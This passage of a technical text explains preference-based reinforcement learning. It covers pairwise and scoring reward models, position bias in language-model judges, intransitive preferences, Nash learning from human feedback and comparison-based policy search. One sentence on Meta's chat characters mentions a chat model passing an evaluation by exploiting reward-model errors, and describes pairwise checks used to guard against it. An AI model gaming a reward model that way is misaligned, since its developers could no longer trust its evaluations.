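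The method finds states that occur in both runs. Suppose two runs of the delivery robot both pass through the lobby and the lift landing, but the robot's actions in both places differ between the runs. If the judge prefers the first run, we can't tell from that preference alone whether the robot made the better choice in the lobby, on the landing, or in both.

Wirth and Fürnkranz call a shared state decisive if the preferred run took the better action there. They make three assumptions:

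- The reason for the preference lies in the shared states, provided that the policy is optimal everywhere else.
- Before the judge answers, each shared state has a 50% chance of being decisive.
- The probability that the judge prefers the run equals the proportion of shared states that are decisive.

With two shared states, there may be zero, one or two decisive states. The prior probabilities are ¼, ½ and ¼, and the judge would prefer the first run with probability 0, ½ or 1. Bayes' theorem combines these numbers. After the judge has preferred the first run, the probability of no decisive states is 0, and one and two are equally likely at ½ each. The probability that the robot's lobby action was better is then

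½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾.

For n shared states, the same calculation gives

(n + 1) / (2n).

This probability is 100% for one shared state, 75% for two, 55% for ten and 51% for fifty. One comparison of long runs thus provides many pieces of very weak evidence. The method spreads the credit evenly across the shared states, and only further comparisons can show which of them mattered. The classifiers learn these probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and their weighted votes determine the policy.

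The first assumption is the most doubtful. Early in training, the policy is far from optimal, and the judge may prefer a run because of something that happened in a state the other run never reached. The method also requires runs to revisit exactly the same states. This is common in a grid world, but a robot's position and speed vary continuously, so it rarely returns to exactly the same state and the designer has to divide its states into a limited number of cells.

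A second paper, *EPMC* (2013), kept learning from intermediate states but estimated the relative Q-value of two actions, which can express how much better one is. Its method did better than a closely related method based on probabilities on the mountain car, the pendulum and the acrobot. It learned somewhat more slowly than SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that receives numerical rewards, but its final policies were almost as good or better.

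The algorithms became less wasteful in other ways. The 2012 version tried every action, however unpromising, in every sampled state. In the later framework that Wirth describes, the agent uses earlier results to choose which actions to try, and it changes the policy gradually instead of training a new one from scratch each round.

### Why information does not travel between states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can use what it knows about one state to evaluate another. The Bellman equation makes this possible. For the best policy, it is

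Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) max Q\*(s′, a′),

where the sum is over the possible next states s′ and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If a robot takes one minute to reach the lift, and the lift is two minutes from the destination, the robot can add the two numbers without driving the rest of the way.

Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to develop a preference-based version of Q-learning, a standard method that relies on the Bellman equation, but they found no equivalent of that equation for preferences. They called this equivalent the key missing link. For example, a robot may know that the lift is better than the stairs on one floor, and that the ramp is better than the corridor on another. It can't work out from these rankings alone which floor to head for, because neither includes a quantity that it can carry back to an earlier decision. Fürnkranz and colleagues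 also left open when it is possible to reconstruct the best overall policy from preferences between actions in individual states.

Without such an equation, the algorithm has to evaluate an action by running the policy to the end. It must also start runs from any state it samples, trying each action in turn. A simulator allows this, but a real robot would have to return to the same position many times, and a real patient can't go back to the third month of treatment to try another dose.

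The number of classifiers is another limit. The method needs one for each pair of actions, or k(k − 1)/2 for k actions, which means 3 classifiers for 3 actions, 36 for 9, 136 for 17 and 499,500 for 1,000. Each comparison trains only one classifier, which limits the training time, and evaluating about k log k of them is enough to find the winning action. The main obstacle is the memory needed to store them all. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a related method that handled up to 1,000 labels, but they advise against using their own for very large sets of actions.

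Even with few actions, a utility function may make better use of scarce comparisons, as it did in the acrobot experiment.

### Judging two answers from a language model

For a language model, each possible answer to a prompt is an action, so there are far too many actions to train a classifier for every pair. Developers instead train one neural network that takes the prompt and any two answers and predicts which answer is better. Unlike separate classifiers for each pair, this network can compare answers that nobody has judged.

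Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe both a pairwise model and a scoring model for Meta's social chat characters. The scoring model, which they call pointwise, reads one answer at a time and gives it a score r. With x for the prompt and conversation so far, the two models predict a preference for answer y₀ over y₁ as follows:

Scoring: P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ( r(x, y₀) − r(x, y₁) )

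Pairwise: P(y₀ ≻ y₁) = σ( s(x, y₀, y₁) )

Here σ is the logistic function. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model from earlier. The second is more general because s need not be the difference between two separate scores. The network can also compare the answers directly, for instance by detecting a fact that one includes and the other omits.

Nie and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same comparisons, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. Three annotators compared how engaging the two answers in each pair were. The researchers trained the models on three versions of the data and tested them on two sets of labels. One test set contained only pairs on which all three annotators agreed, and the other used one annotator's label, chosen at random.

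| Training data | Scoring, unanimous labels | Pairwise, unanimous labels | Scoring, random labels | Pairwise, random labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous pairs only | 70.9% | 72.9% | 59.0% | 60.6% |
| All labels, including conflicts | 70.6% | 72.1% | 58.9% | 61.5% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 72.5% | 60.2% | 60.7% |

The pairwise model was more accurate in all six cases, but only by 0.5 to 2.6 percentage points. The choice of test labels changed accuracy by more than ten points. Much of the error on the random labels probably reflects disagreement among the annotators, which neither kind of model could remove.

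### When the order of the answers matters

Unlike a scoring model's prediction, a pairwise network's prediction may depend on which answer comes first. The 2012 method used one classifier for each pair and defined f(b, a) as 1 − f(a, b). A neural network does not necessarily satisfy this rule when its inputs are swapped. Nie and colleagues put the better answer first or second at random during training, which discourages the network from favouring a position but does not guarantee consistency.

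The effect can be large when language models judge pairs of answers. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) tested how well they could pick the correct one of two mathematical proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 chose correctly 85.0% of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7% when it came second. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a smaller model specialized in proofs, mostly chose whichever proof came first, so its figures were 94.9% and 9.8%.

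Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, tested whether training could solve this problem. They trained language models to reason about answers before judging them, using 22,000 artificial pairs with a known better answer. Pairwise judges named the better answer in a pair, while scoring judges scored one answer at a time from 0 to 10. The scoring judges learned from the same pairs and earned a reward when they scored the better answer higher.

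The next table gives results on pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. "Right in both orders" means the judge picked the correct answer whichever came first. A scoring judge's scores don't depend on the order, but the two answers can tie. The last column averages the results from both orders for pairwise judges and, for scoring judges, assumes a coin toss decides each tie.

| Judge | Parameters | Right in both orders | Reversed verdicts or ties | Average accuracy |
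| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairwise | 8 billion | 39.1% | 36.8% | 58.8% |
| Pairwise, rewarded for consistency | 8 billion | 43.9% | 28.7% | 58.3% |
| Scoring | 8 billion | 53.8% | 9.4% | 58.5% |
| Pairwise | 70 billion | 61.2% | 21.9% | 72.6% |
| Scoring | 70 billion | 65.0% | 13.7% | 71.9% |

By the stricter measure, scoring is clearly better for the small model and somewhat better for the large one. On a second benchmark, JudgeBench, scoring was again better for the small model, but the two large judges tied at 60.0%. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that scoring is an effective remedy for position bias. But the average accuracies in the table are nearly identical, so the pairwise judges were about as good at identifying the better answer, only less consistent. Rewarding the small pairwise judge for consistency reduced reversed verdicts without raising its average accuracy.

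Along with Meta's results, this suggests that reading both answers together improves accuracy only slightly, if at all. The studies differ too much to show when that gain appears. Meta's models predicted which chat reply people found more engaging, while the table above concerns correctness. Also, only the *J1* judges wrote out their reasoning.

### The cost of comparing many answers

*RewardAnything* (2025) points out that the computation needed to score answers grows in proportion to their number, while the computation needed to compare every pair grows with the square of that number. Sixteen answers to a prompt need 16 scores but 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge compares each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament can pick a winner with only 15 comparisons, but reinforcement learning usually needs a number for every answer, including the losers, so that training can make each answer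 more or less probable.

A developer can get those numbers by adding up the votes, as Fürnkranz and colleagues did for actions. An answer's total then depends on which other answers the policy produced. A scoring model gives an answer the same score whatever the other answers are, and the developer can reuse that score. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a 2025 survey, therefore recommends scoring models for most reinforcement learning and for filtering large datasets, and pairwise models where relative judgements are easier or more reliable than absolute ones.

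Nie and colleagues use the scoring model to guide the chat model's training, then use both kinds of model to estimate how often the chat model's answers beat those of its previous version. Including the second kind makes it harder for the chat model to pass this evaluation by exploiting errors in the scoring model.

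## When no utility function fits the comparisons

A scoring model can represent only some patterns of preference. The patterns it can represent depend on whether its scores must rank options, rank gambles between options, or predict how often people choose each option.

### Ranking, gambling and predicting

We can rank a finite set of options with numbers if any two options are comparable (ties are allowed) and the preferences are transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. We set each option's utility to the number of options that it is at least as good as. If A is better than B, every option counted for B is also counted for A. A itself is counted for A but not for B, so A gets the higher number.

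Wirth and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a scalar utility function always exists if no trajectories are incomparable. This is false as stated, because the preferences must also be transitive. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, every pair is comparable, but no numbers satisfy U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A). They may have taken transitivity for granted, since they call such preferences a "total order", which normally implies it. But they explain the term as exactly one strict preference holding for each pair, which is also true of a cycle.

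For the claim they cite von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose theorem is about gambles and requires more. Choosing a policy means choosing between gambles, and knowing that a cure is better than illness and illness better than death doesn't tell us whether to risk death for a cure. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, restate the theorem for this setting. The expected sum of some reward function ranks all the probability distributions over trajectories correctly if and only if the preferences are complete, transitive and meet two further conditions:

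- **Convexity.** Distribution P is at least as good as Q exactly when a mixture of P with any third distribution R is at least as good as the same mixture of Q with R.
- **Interpolation.** If Q lies between P and R in preference, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.

The reward in this theorem may depend on everything that has happened so far. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a reward that depends only on the current state and action, the kind most of the methods above try to learn.

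The Bradley-Terry model has the strictest requirement, which is that the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. The earlier variant of the three-route example, with only a 60% share for A over C, does not meet it, even though its majorities rank the routes A, B, C.

### Incomparable options

In the chemotherapy experiment, two treatments were incomparable if one left a smaller tumour and the other was less toxic. Many utility functions still agree with every preference the judge expressed, but they differ in how they rank the incomparable pairs. Whichever one the algorithm picks, it adds a trade-off between tumour size and toxicity that nobody stated.

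Equal utilities can't represent incomparable options. Suppose a doctor finds treatments X and Y incomparable, and we give both a utility of 5. A third treatment, identical to X but slightly less toxic, must then get more than 5, which ranks it above Y. But the doctor may be just as unable to choose between the new treatment and Y.

Wirth and Fürnkranz pointed out in 2013 that incomparable pairs can leave no single best option, only a Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats. Someone then has to choose from that set. An interface that forces an answer hides the incomparability. A doctor comparing two such treatments has to pick one, perhaps inconsistently, and the algorithm treats the result as evidence that the two are almost equally good.

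### Optimal policies without a reward function

Preferences can also be complete and transitive but violate the conditions for gambles. Colaço Carr and colleagues give an example involving unacceptable risk, which we can apply to a hospital. The hospital ranks treatments with no risk of death by expected benefit. It ranks all other treatments below these, from lowest risk to highest.

No reward function can express this ranking. Interpolation fails because no mixture of death and full recovery is exactly as good as a mild illness. The mixture is worse than the illness if it includes any chance of death, and better if it includes none. Convexity also fails. Suppose the hospital prefers safe treatment X to safe treatment Y, and we replace each with a coin toss between that treatment and death. Both gambles carry a 50% risk of death, so the hospital ranks them equally, even though it prefers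 X to Y.

The hospital can still have an optimal policy. Colaço Carr and colleagues replace convexity with a weaker condition called consistency, which requires that if P is at least as good as Q, a mixture of P and R is at least as good as the same mixture of Q and R. Mixing can then erase a preference, as the coin toss did, but not reverse it. They prove that complete, transitive and consistent preferences guarantee a deterministic optimal policy in any task with a fixed length and finitely many observations and actions.

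The proof works backwards from the last step, where the agent takes the action that leads to the best distribution over complete trajectories. It does the same one step earlier, treating its later choices as fixed, and so on back to the start. Consistency guarantees that switching to a better plan for one possible observation can't make the overall plan worse, which is needed because the agent doesn't know what it will observe next.

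Without consistency, there may be no optimal policy even if the preferences are complete and transitive. In one counterexample, an agent acts twice, with a coin toss in between. At the start, it prefers to press a button as rarely as possible. But if it has not pressed the button and the coin comes up heads, it prefers to press it. The plan that is best at the start is therefore no longer best after heads. No optimal policy exists, because an optimal policy has to be best from every point the agent can reach.

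This partly supplies what Fürnkranz and colleagues called the key missing link, an equivalent of the Bellman equation for preferences. The backward rule includes the Bellman equation as a special case, but it doesn't give the agent a number to carry from one state to another, because each step still compares distributions over complete trajectories. Judges normally compare single trajectories, so the theorem shows when a solution exists but not how to learn it from their answers. The optimal policy may also depend on the whole history. An agent with limited memory can act optimally only if histories it can't tell apart share an optimal action.

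### A cycle among the three routes

The theorem requires transitivity, so it doesn't apply when preferences form a cycle. Suppose people still prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, but now prefer C to A 90% of the time.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best Bradley-Terry fit always reproduces each option's average win rate, which makes the fit easy to find. If each pair is compared equally often, A averages 45% (80% against B and 10% against C), B also averages 45% (20% against A and 70% against C), and C averages 60% (90% against A and 30% against B). The fit therefore gives A and B the same utility, and gives C a 60% chance of beating either.

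| Preference | Observed share | Bradley-Terry prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 80% | 50% |
| B over C | 70% | 40% |
| C over A | 90% | 60% |

Every prediction is 30 points too low. A policy that maximizes the fitted utility always takes route C, although 70% of judgements favour B over C. Adding up votes, as in preference-based policy iteration, also selects C.

The result also depends on how often people judged each pair. If they had compared A with C only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the same shares would produce utilities of 1.51 for A, 0.52 for B and 0 for C, and the policy would always take A. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't represent the preferences exactly, the fitted utilities depend on how often each option appears in the data. A sufficiently flexible preference model with enough data would learn the three observed shares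 in both cases.

### A mixture that no route beats

Even with a preference model, the robot has no best route, since each route loses to another. But it can choose at random, taking A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. We want to choose these so that no single route beats the mixture more than half the time.

It is enough to count how far each share is above or below 50%. A is 0.3 above against B, B is 0.2 above against C, and C is 0.4 above against A. Each route breaks even against the mixture if

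Route A: 0.3b − 0.4c = 0

Route B: 0.2c − 0.3a = 0

Route C: 0.4a − 0.2b = 0

The first equation gives b = 4c/3 and the second gives a = 2c/3. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the robot should take A with probability 2/9, B with probability 4/9 and C with probability 3/9. We can check this for C, which wins 90% of the time against A, 30% against B and 50% against itself:

(2/9 × 0.9) + (4/9 × 0.3) + (3/9 × 0.5) = 0.5

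B tied for last in the Bradley-Terry fit, but the robot takes it most often because it is the only route that beats C.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls such a policy a von Neumann winner. It is the policy π that makes its worst result against any rival π′ as good as possible:

π\* = the policy π that maximizes min P(π ≻ π′), with the minimum over all policies π′

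Here P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a judge prefers an option drawn from π to one drawn from π′. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists for any finite set of options. Its worst-case win rate is always 50%, since a rival can copy it. If a majority prefers one option to each of the others, the policy always chooses that option. In the original example, the robot would always take A.

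### Cycles among policies when outcomes have fixed utilities

Policies can form a cycle even when every outcome has a fixed utility and the judge never makes a mistake. In an example from Munos and colleagues, each of three policies produces one of three outcomes with equal probability.

| Policy | Utilities of its outcomes | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| Second | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
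| Third | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

Drawing one outcome from the first policy and one from the second gives nine equally likely pairs. The first policy's 2 and 4 each beat only the second policy's 1, and its 9 beats all three outcomes, so the first policy wins in five of the nine pairs. The second policy beats the third with the same probability, 5/9, and the third beats the first, which completes the cycle that probabilistic dominance allows.

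The cycle arises because a win counts the same whether the margin is 1 or 8. If we change the 9 to a 90, the first policy's mean rises to 32, but the third policy still beats it five times in nine. Someone who trusts the utilities would then always choose the first policy, while someone who cares only about win rates would mix all three as before. So a cycle among policies can arise even when a utility function exists, if the method compares policies by how often they win.

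The same numbers also illustrate disagreement among people if the three columns are the scores that three people give to three answers. Each person has a consistent ranking, but two of the three prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. The cycle involves no labelling error, and asking each person again would not remove it.

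### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues proposed training language models to find the von Neumann winner. They first train a preference model on comparisons, then treat training as a game in which two players each choose a policy for answering a prompt, and each aims to produce the answer that the preference model favours. If both players use a von Neumann winner, they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing policy alone.

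The preference model is most reliable for answers like those in its training data, so Munos and colleagues penalize both players for moving away from a reference policy μ:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ)

The larger τ is, the closer the policies stay to μ. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

Finding the equilibrium is harder than maximizing a score because the best reply keeps changing. If the robot mostly takes A, the best reply is C. The best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. With many standard algorithms, the policies can keep cycling this way, and only their average approaches the equilibrium. For a large language model, using that average would mean storing many versions of the model.

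Their algorithm, Nash-MD, avoids this by choosing a different opponent. In each round, it blends the current policy with the reference policy and then makes answers that beat the blend more probable:

new π(y) ∝ blend(y) × exp( η P(y ≻ blend) )

The number η sets the step size. With suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8 / (τ²(T + 1)) after T rounds. This proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every answer and doesn't extend to neural networks.

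Munos and colleagues tested neural-network versions on summarizing Reddit posts, with a larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. The best version trained against a mixture of the current policy and a small share of the reference policy. It beat a policy trained on a reward model 59.8% of the time. The version trained against a copy of the current policy did so 48.9% of the time, and the version trained only against the fixed starting policy 14.8%. This last version beat the starting policy 94.3% of the time, so learning to beat one weak opponent had not prepared it well for others.

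They warn against reading this as a fair contest between the two approaches, because they had not tuned each method carefully and the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality. The result also provides little evidence about cycles, because the best version beat all 13 other policies in the experiment, so there was no need to mix them.

### A successor without the guarantees

Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues proposed in 2024, defines an answer's reward as its expected win rate against the current policy. That reward changes as the policy changes, so the algorithm works in rounds. In theory, the average of the policies from all rounds converges to the equilibrium. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), Tsai, Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the practical version and tested it on two open-weight models. In each round, the model writes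 several answers to every prompt, GPT-4o rates them and one of its own, and the model trains on pairs whose ratings differ clearly.

They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge compares the model's answers with another model's. The win rates below are against GPT-4o and are adjusted for judges' tendency to favour longer answers.

| Model | Before training | After three rounds |
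| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7% | 45.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 18.4% |

These are large gains, but each comes from a single run, and GPT-4o was both the teacher and the judge. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that model judges favour systems trained on the judges' own output. When larger open-weight models did the rating, the Llama model kept 62% of its gain and the Mistral model kept 82%.

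The gains also don't show that handling cycles helps, because GPT-4o rates each answer on a numerical scale, and ratings on one scale can't form a cycle. The practical version also keeps one policy, whereas the theory calls for the average of all of them. Tsai and colleagues report that SimPO, a method that assumes a utility for each answer, brought another 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 44.7% on the public leaderboard. INPO, which seeks the equilibrium using a pairwise model, brought a related model to 42.6%. The starting models differed, so these results don't show that SimPO is better, but they don't show a clear advantage for the equilibrium methods either.

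Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that the standard iterative approach can also learn slowly, because it may try too few different answers. Its accumulated losses can then grow exponentially as the penalty for leaving the reference policy shrinks. Their proposed version explores deliberately, which removes this exponential growth.

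### How often cycles occur

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that if three or more people each rank the answers at random, with better answers more likely to come higher, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

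This theorem is weaker evidence against reward models than it sounds. In that random model, the probability that a new person prefers one answer to another follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a reward model could still describe the wider population perfectly. With a fixed set of answers of unequal quality, the majority preferences of a large enough group would almost certainly contain no cycle. The theorem concerns a group of limited size and a growing number of answers, where chance alone makes at least one cycle almost inevitable.

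Cycles seem to be uncommon within one person's judgements. In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, 94 students compared the importance of their own motives, with ties allowed. On average, 4% of their triples were intransitive, and about 60% of the students had no violations. Random answers would have produced intransitive triples 52% of the time, since 14 of the 27 possible patterns violate transitivity. The review *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations as relatively scarce.

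Psychologists disagree about whether the remaining cycles reflect people's actual preferences. Someone with a consistent ranking will occasionally produce a cycle by choosing carelessly between close options. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, objected that the original study had classified people as intransitive without modelling variation in their choices, and reclassified the participants using two models that allowed for it. But Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, found in two datasets that noise around a transitive preference could not explain a substantial proportion of the violations of transitivity. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries like the three policies above, where each tends to beat the next, and reported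 cycles that noise did not explain. So some people do have cyclic preferences, at least over options chosen to produce them.

Language models that act as judges have produced cycles more often. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judgements of long answers and found violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), the rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was 10.8%. Newer models may do better than these. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), Wang, Lobanova and colleagues had 20 models choose which of two questions to answer, and found that more capable models produced fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67).

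Some of those cycles come from the order in which the options are shown. If a model always picks whichever option comes first and the order is random, its choices are random too, and a quarter of its triples will be cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60. Just as three people's rankings can combine into a Condorcet cycle, one model's answers can also form a cycle if they come from several consistent rankings, as *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes.

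*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) argues on practical grounds for a single utility function. Its developers accept that human preferences are often intransitive, but they find that cycles usually appear as small clusters of inconsistent labels on similar prompts and answers. They correct these labels or give them less weight, then fit a Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation. Pairwise models had only a small advantage in Meta's chat experiments, which also supports using a single utility function, and that advantage may have causes other than cycles.

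A scalar utility is probably adequate for most current uses, because many of the cycles it misses are errors or involve nearly equal options, where a wrong choice does little harm. The evidence for this is weakest for majority cycles among people who disagree, because the studies of human judgement above looked for cycles within individuals. If three groups of similar size each have a firm and different ranking, as in the example of the three answers, correcting the inconsistent labels would remove a real disagreement from the data.

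## Searching among policies directly

The algorithms described so far model the judge's preferences and then derive a policy from the model. An algorithm can also search directly among policies that differ only in a list of parameters θ. It can estimate the probability that each θ gives the policy the judge wants, or run many policies and keep those whose runs win comparisons most often.

### Inferring the policy the judge has in mind

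*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) assumes that the judge has a target policy in mind, perhaps one the judge could recognize but not demonstrate. The judge watches two short runs that start in the same state and picks the one closer to the target. The algorithm must infer the target's parameters from these choices.

The method starts from a prior distribution over θ. In the experiments, θ contains a weight for each pairing of a state feature with an action, and an action becomes more probable as its weighted sum of features rises. Each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 2, so very large weights are improbable.

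Next, the algorithm needs the probability of each answer, supposing that a particular θ is the target. It measures how far apart two trajectories are by comparing them step by step:

distance(τ, τ′) = Σₜ ( ‖sₜ − s′ₜ‖ + ‖aₜ − a′ₜ‖ )

Here ‖s − s′‖ is the straight-line distance between two states written as lists of numbers. Let D(τ, θ) be the average distance between τ and the runs that policy θ would produce from the same start. Then

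P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂ | θ) = Φ( ( D(τ₂, θ) − D(τ₁, θ) ) / σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the Gaussian likelihood for utilities. The judge usually prefers the run that is more like what θ would have done, and makes most mistakes when the two runs are about equally far from it. (The 2017 survey by Wirth and colleagues prints the two distances the other way round, which would make the judge prefer the less similar run.)

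For example, suppose the only parameter is how far the delivery robot keeps from a corridor wall, and the target is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 metres with equal probability. The judge sees two ten-step runs, one at 0.6 metres and one at 0.8, and prefers the first. We can set σ to 1 and consider only the distance from the wall, ignoring the first moments, when the robot moves into position.

| Target | Distance to first run | Distance to second run | Chance of preferring the first | Probability after the answer |
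| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 m | 0 | 2 | 97.7% | 65% |
| 0.7 m | 1 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 0.8 m | 2 | 0 | 2.3% | 2% |

With a dozen or more weights, the algorithm cannot list every possible target, so it draws a sample of parameter vectors from the posterior. It does this with Hybrid Monte Carlo, which follows the slope of the posterior towards more probable values. It then adopts the most probable vector in the sample. To evaluate a vector, the algorithm has to simulate the policy it defines from the starting state of every question the judge has answered. The algorithm therefore needs a simulator that can start from any state.

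The distance function is the weak point. If the robot covers a metre per step, a run that follows the target's path exactly but starts one step late is as far from the target as one that stays a metre to the side and scrapes the wall. The choice of units also matters. Recording positions in centimetres instead of metres would make them count a hundred times as much relative to the other quantities. Wirth and colleagues consider a meaningful distance hard to define in many domains, especially when the state contains many continuous quantities.

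### Choosing which two runs to show

Wilson and colleagues proposed two ways of choosing questions. In query by disagreement, the algorithm picks a starting state, draws two policies from the posterior and estimates how far apart their runs would be. If the distance exceeds a threshold, it shows the judge one run from each policy. Otherwise it tries another starting state. When σ is 1, the threshold is 1.64. At that distance, a judge whose target matched one run exactly would pick that run 95% of the time. In the corridor example, the algorithm would show the judge the runs at 0.6 and 0.8 metres, which are 2 apart, but not runs at 0.6 and 0.7 metres, which are only 1 apart.

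The other rule, expected belief change, compares many possible questions before choosing one. For each, the algorithm calculates

Σ over both answers of P(answer) × Σ over θ of | new probability of θ − old probability of θ |

and asks the question with the highest total. The runs at 0.6 and 0.8 metres score 0.64 and those at 0.6 and 0.7 metres score 0.61, so it narrowly makes the same choice. This rule took about ten times as much computation as query by disagreement.

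### Results on four simulated tasks

Wilson and colleagues tested both rules against a third that drew the two policies at random from the prior, ignoring all earlier answers. The researchers used rewards only to measure how good the learner's policy was, and never showed them to the learner.

| Task | Policy parameters | Steps in each run shown | Effect of choosing questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
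| Swing an acrobot into a handstand | 12 | 10 | Small, since 25 random questions were enough |
| Drive the mountain car uphill | 16 | 10 | 50 chosen questions matched more than 500 random ones |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 12 | 10 or 20 (the paper gives both) | Large |
| Balance a bicycle | 100 | 300, or a few seconds of riding | Small |

The algorithm eventually learned the target policy on every task, whichever rule it used. On the mountain car and the pole, random questions were wasteful because many different parameter vectors produce almost the same behaviour, so the judge saw two runs that were hard to tell apart, and later questions resembled earlier ones. The 50 questions in the table were chosen by expected belief change, which did slightly better than query by disagreement on every task except the bicycle.

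The bicycle result depended on where the runs began. The bicycle falls from most positions whatever the rider does, so the researchers started the runs close to balance, where good and bad policies produce visibly different behavior. A designer who didn't know which starting states were informative might have to ask many more questions.

The judge was a program with a hand-designed, near-optimal target policy. It compared runs using the distance formula that the learner assumed, including the random errors. The experiments therefore show that the inference works when the model of the judge is correct. A person who prefers a smooth ride to a jerky one, without any particular policy in mind, might not fit the model.

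### Ranking policies by their wins

An algorithm can avoid both the distance function and the target policy by comparing policies with each other. *Preference-based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, 2013) adapts a reward-based method from *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies* (Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, 2009). Both methods use an evolution strategy, which improves a population of candidates through repeated random variation and selection. Selection requires only identifying the best candidates, not measuring how much better they are, so comparisons can replace the rewards.

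Each generation has four steps:

1. Draw a set of candidate parameter vectors at random from a distribution centred on the current best guess.
2. Run each candidate policy repeatedly and compare its runs with those of the other candidates.
3. Rank the candidates by how many rivals each one beats.
4. Keep the best few, and shift the distribution towards them before drawing the next set.

One policy beats another if its runs win more often than they lose. Because these wins can form cycles, the ranking in the third step uses the Copeland score, which is the number of rivals a policy beats. A longer 2014 article by Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues, *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, justifies this choice with the Smith set, the smallest group of candidates whose members all beat everyone outside it. Every member of the Smith set has a higher Copeland score than every non-member,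 so a cycle may leave several policies at the top but can't raise a policy from outside the set above them.

To estimate a win rate, the algorithm compares each of n runs of one policy with each of n runs of the other and takes the share of wins among the n² pairs. If two runs are incomparable, each policy gets half a win. It then puts a confidence interval around the estimate. For a single pair of policies, the interval

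estimated win rate ± √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

contains the true win rate with probability at least 1 − δ. If the whole interval lies above 50%, the algorithm concludes that the first policy is better. Suppose we want to be 95% sure. An estimated win rate of 60% then requires 185 runs of each policy, and 55% requires 738.

Most candidates need fewer runs, because the method compares them in a race. After every round of runs, it selects any policy that has surely beaten enough rivals to be among the best and discards any that has surely lost to too many. It then runs only the policies that could still affect the result. Because it draws many conclusions in one race, it uses wider intervals than the formula above.

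Let Δ be the gap between 50% and a policy's win rate against its closest rival in the race. Busa-Fekete and colleagues proved that the number of runs the policy needs grows in proportion to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples that number. The result requires that no two policies be exactly evenly matched. The constant in the theorem looks too small, because the confidence interval at the sample size it gives still extends 1.4 times the gap on either side of the estimate. The growth with 1/Δ² doesn't depend on that constant.

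In practice the method often uses less certain rankings. In the 2014 experiments, the algorithm first limited each policy to three runs, then raised the limit by a quarter whenever a race ended undecided, up to a maximum of 100. With three runs and the 20% error probability the researchers chose, even the single-pair interval extends 62 percentage points on either side, so no comparison could be decisive. This may do little harm, since a later generation can correct a poor selection. The researchers suggest that near-certainty in each race may not be worth the extra runs.

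Busa-Fekete and colleagues also tested the race on its own, with random numbers in place of policies. The race had to find the five best of ten probability distributions using at most 300 draws from each, and they repeated this 1,000 times at each level of difficulty. In its basic form, the comparison-based race used fewer draws than the reward-based one and was at least as accurate in most cases. They attribute this to the statistical efficiency of win rates. Part of the advantage may also come from the intervals, which for rewards widen with the range of possible values. The reward-based race had to assume a range of eight for the normal distributions, whereas a win counts as at most one.

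### Death rates in the cancer simulation

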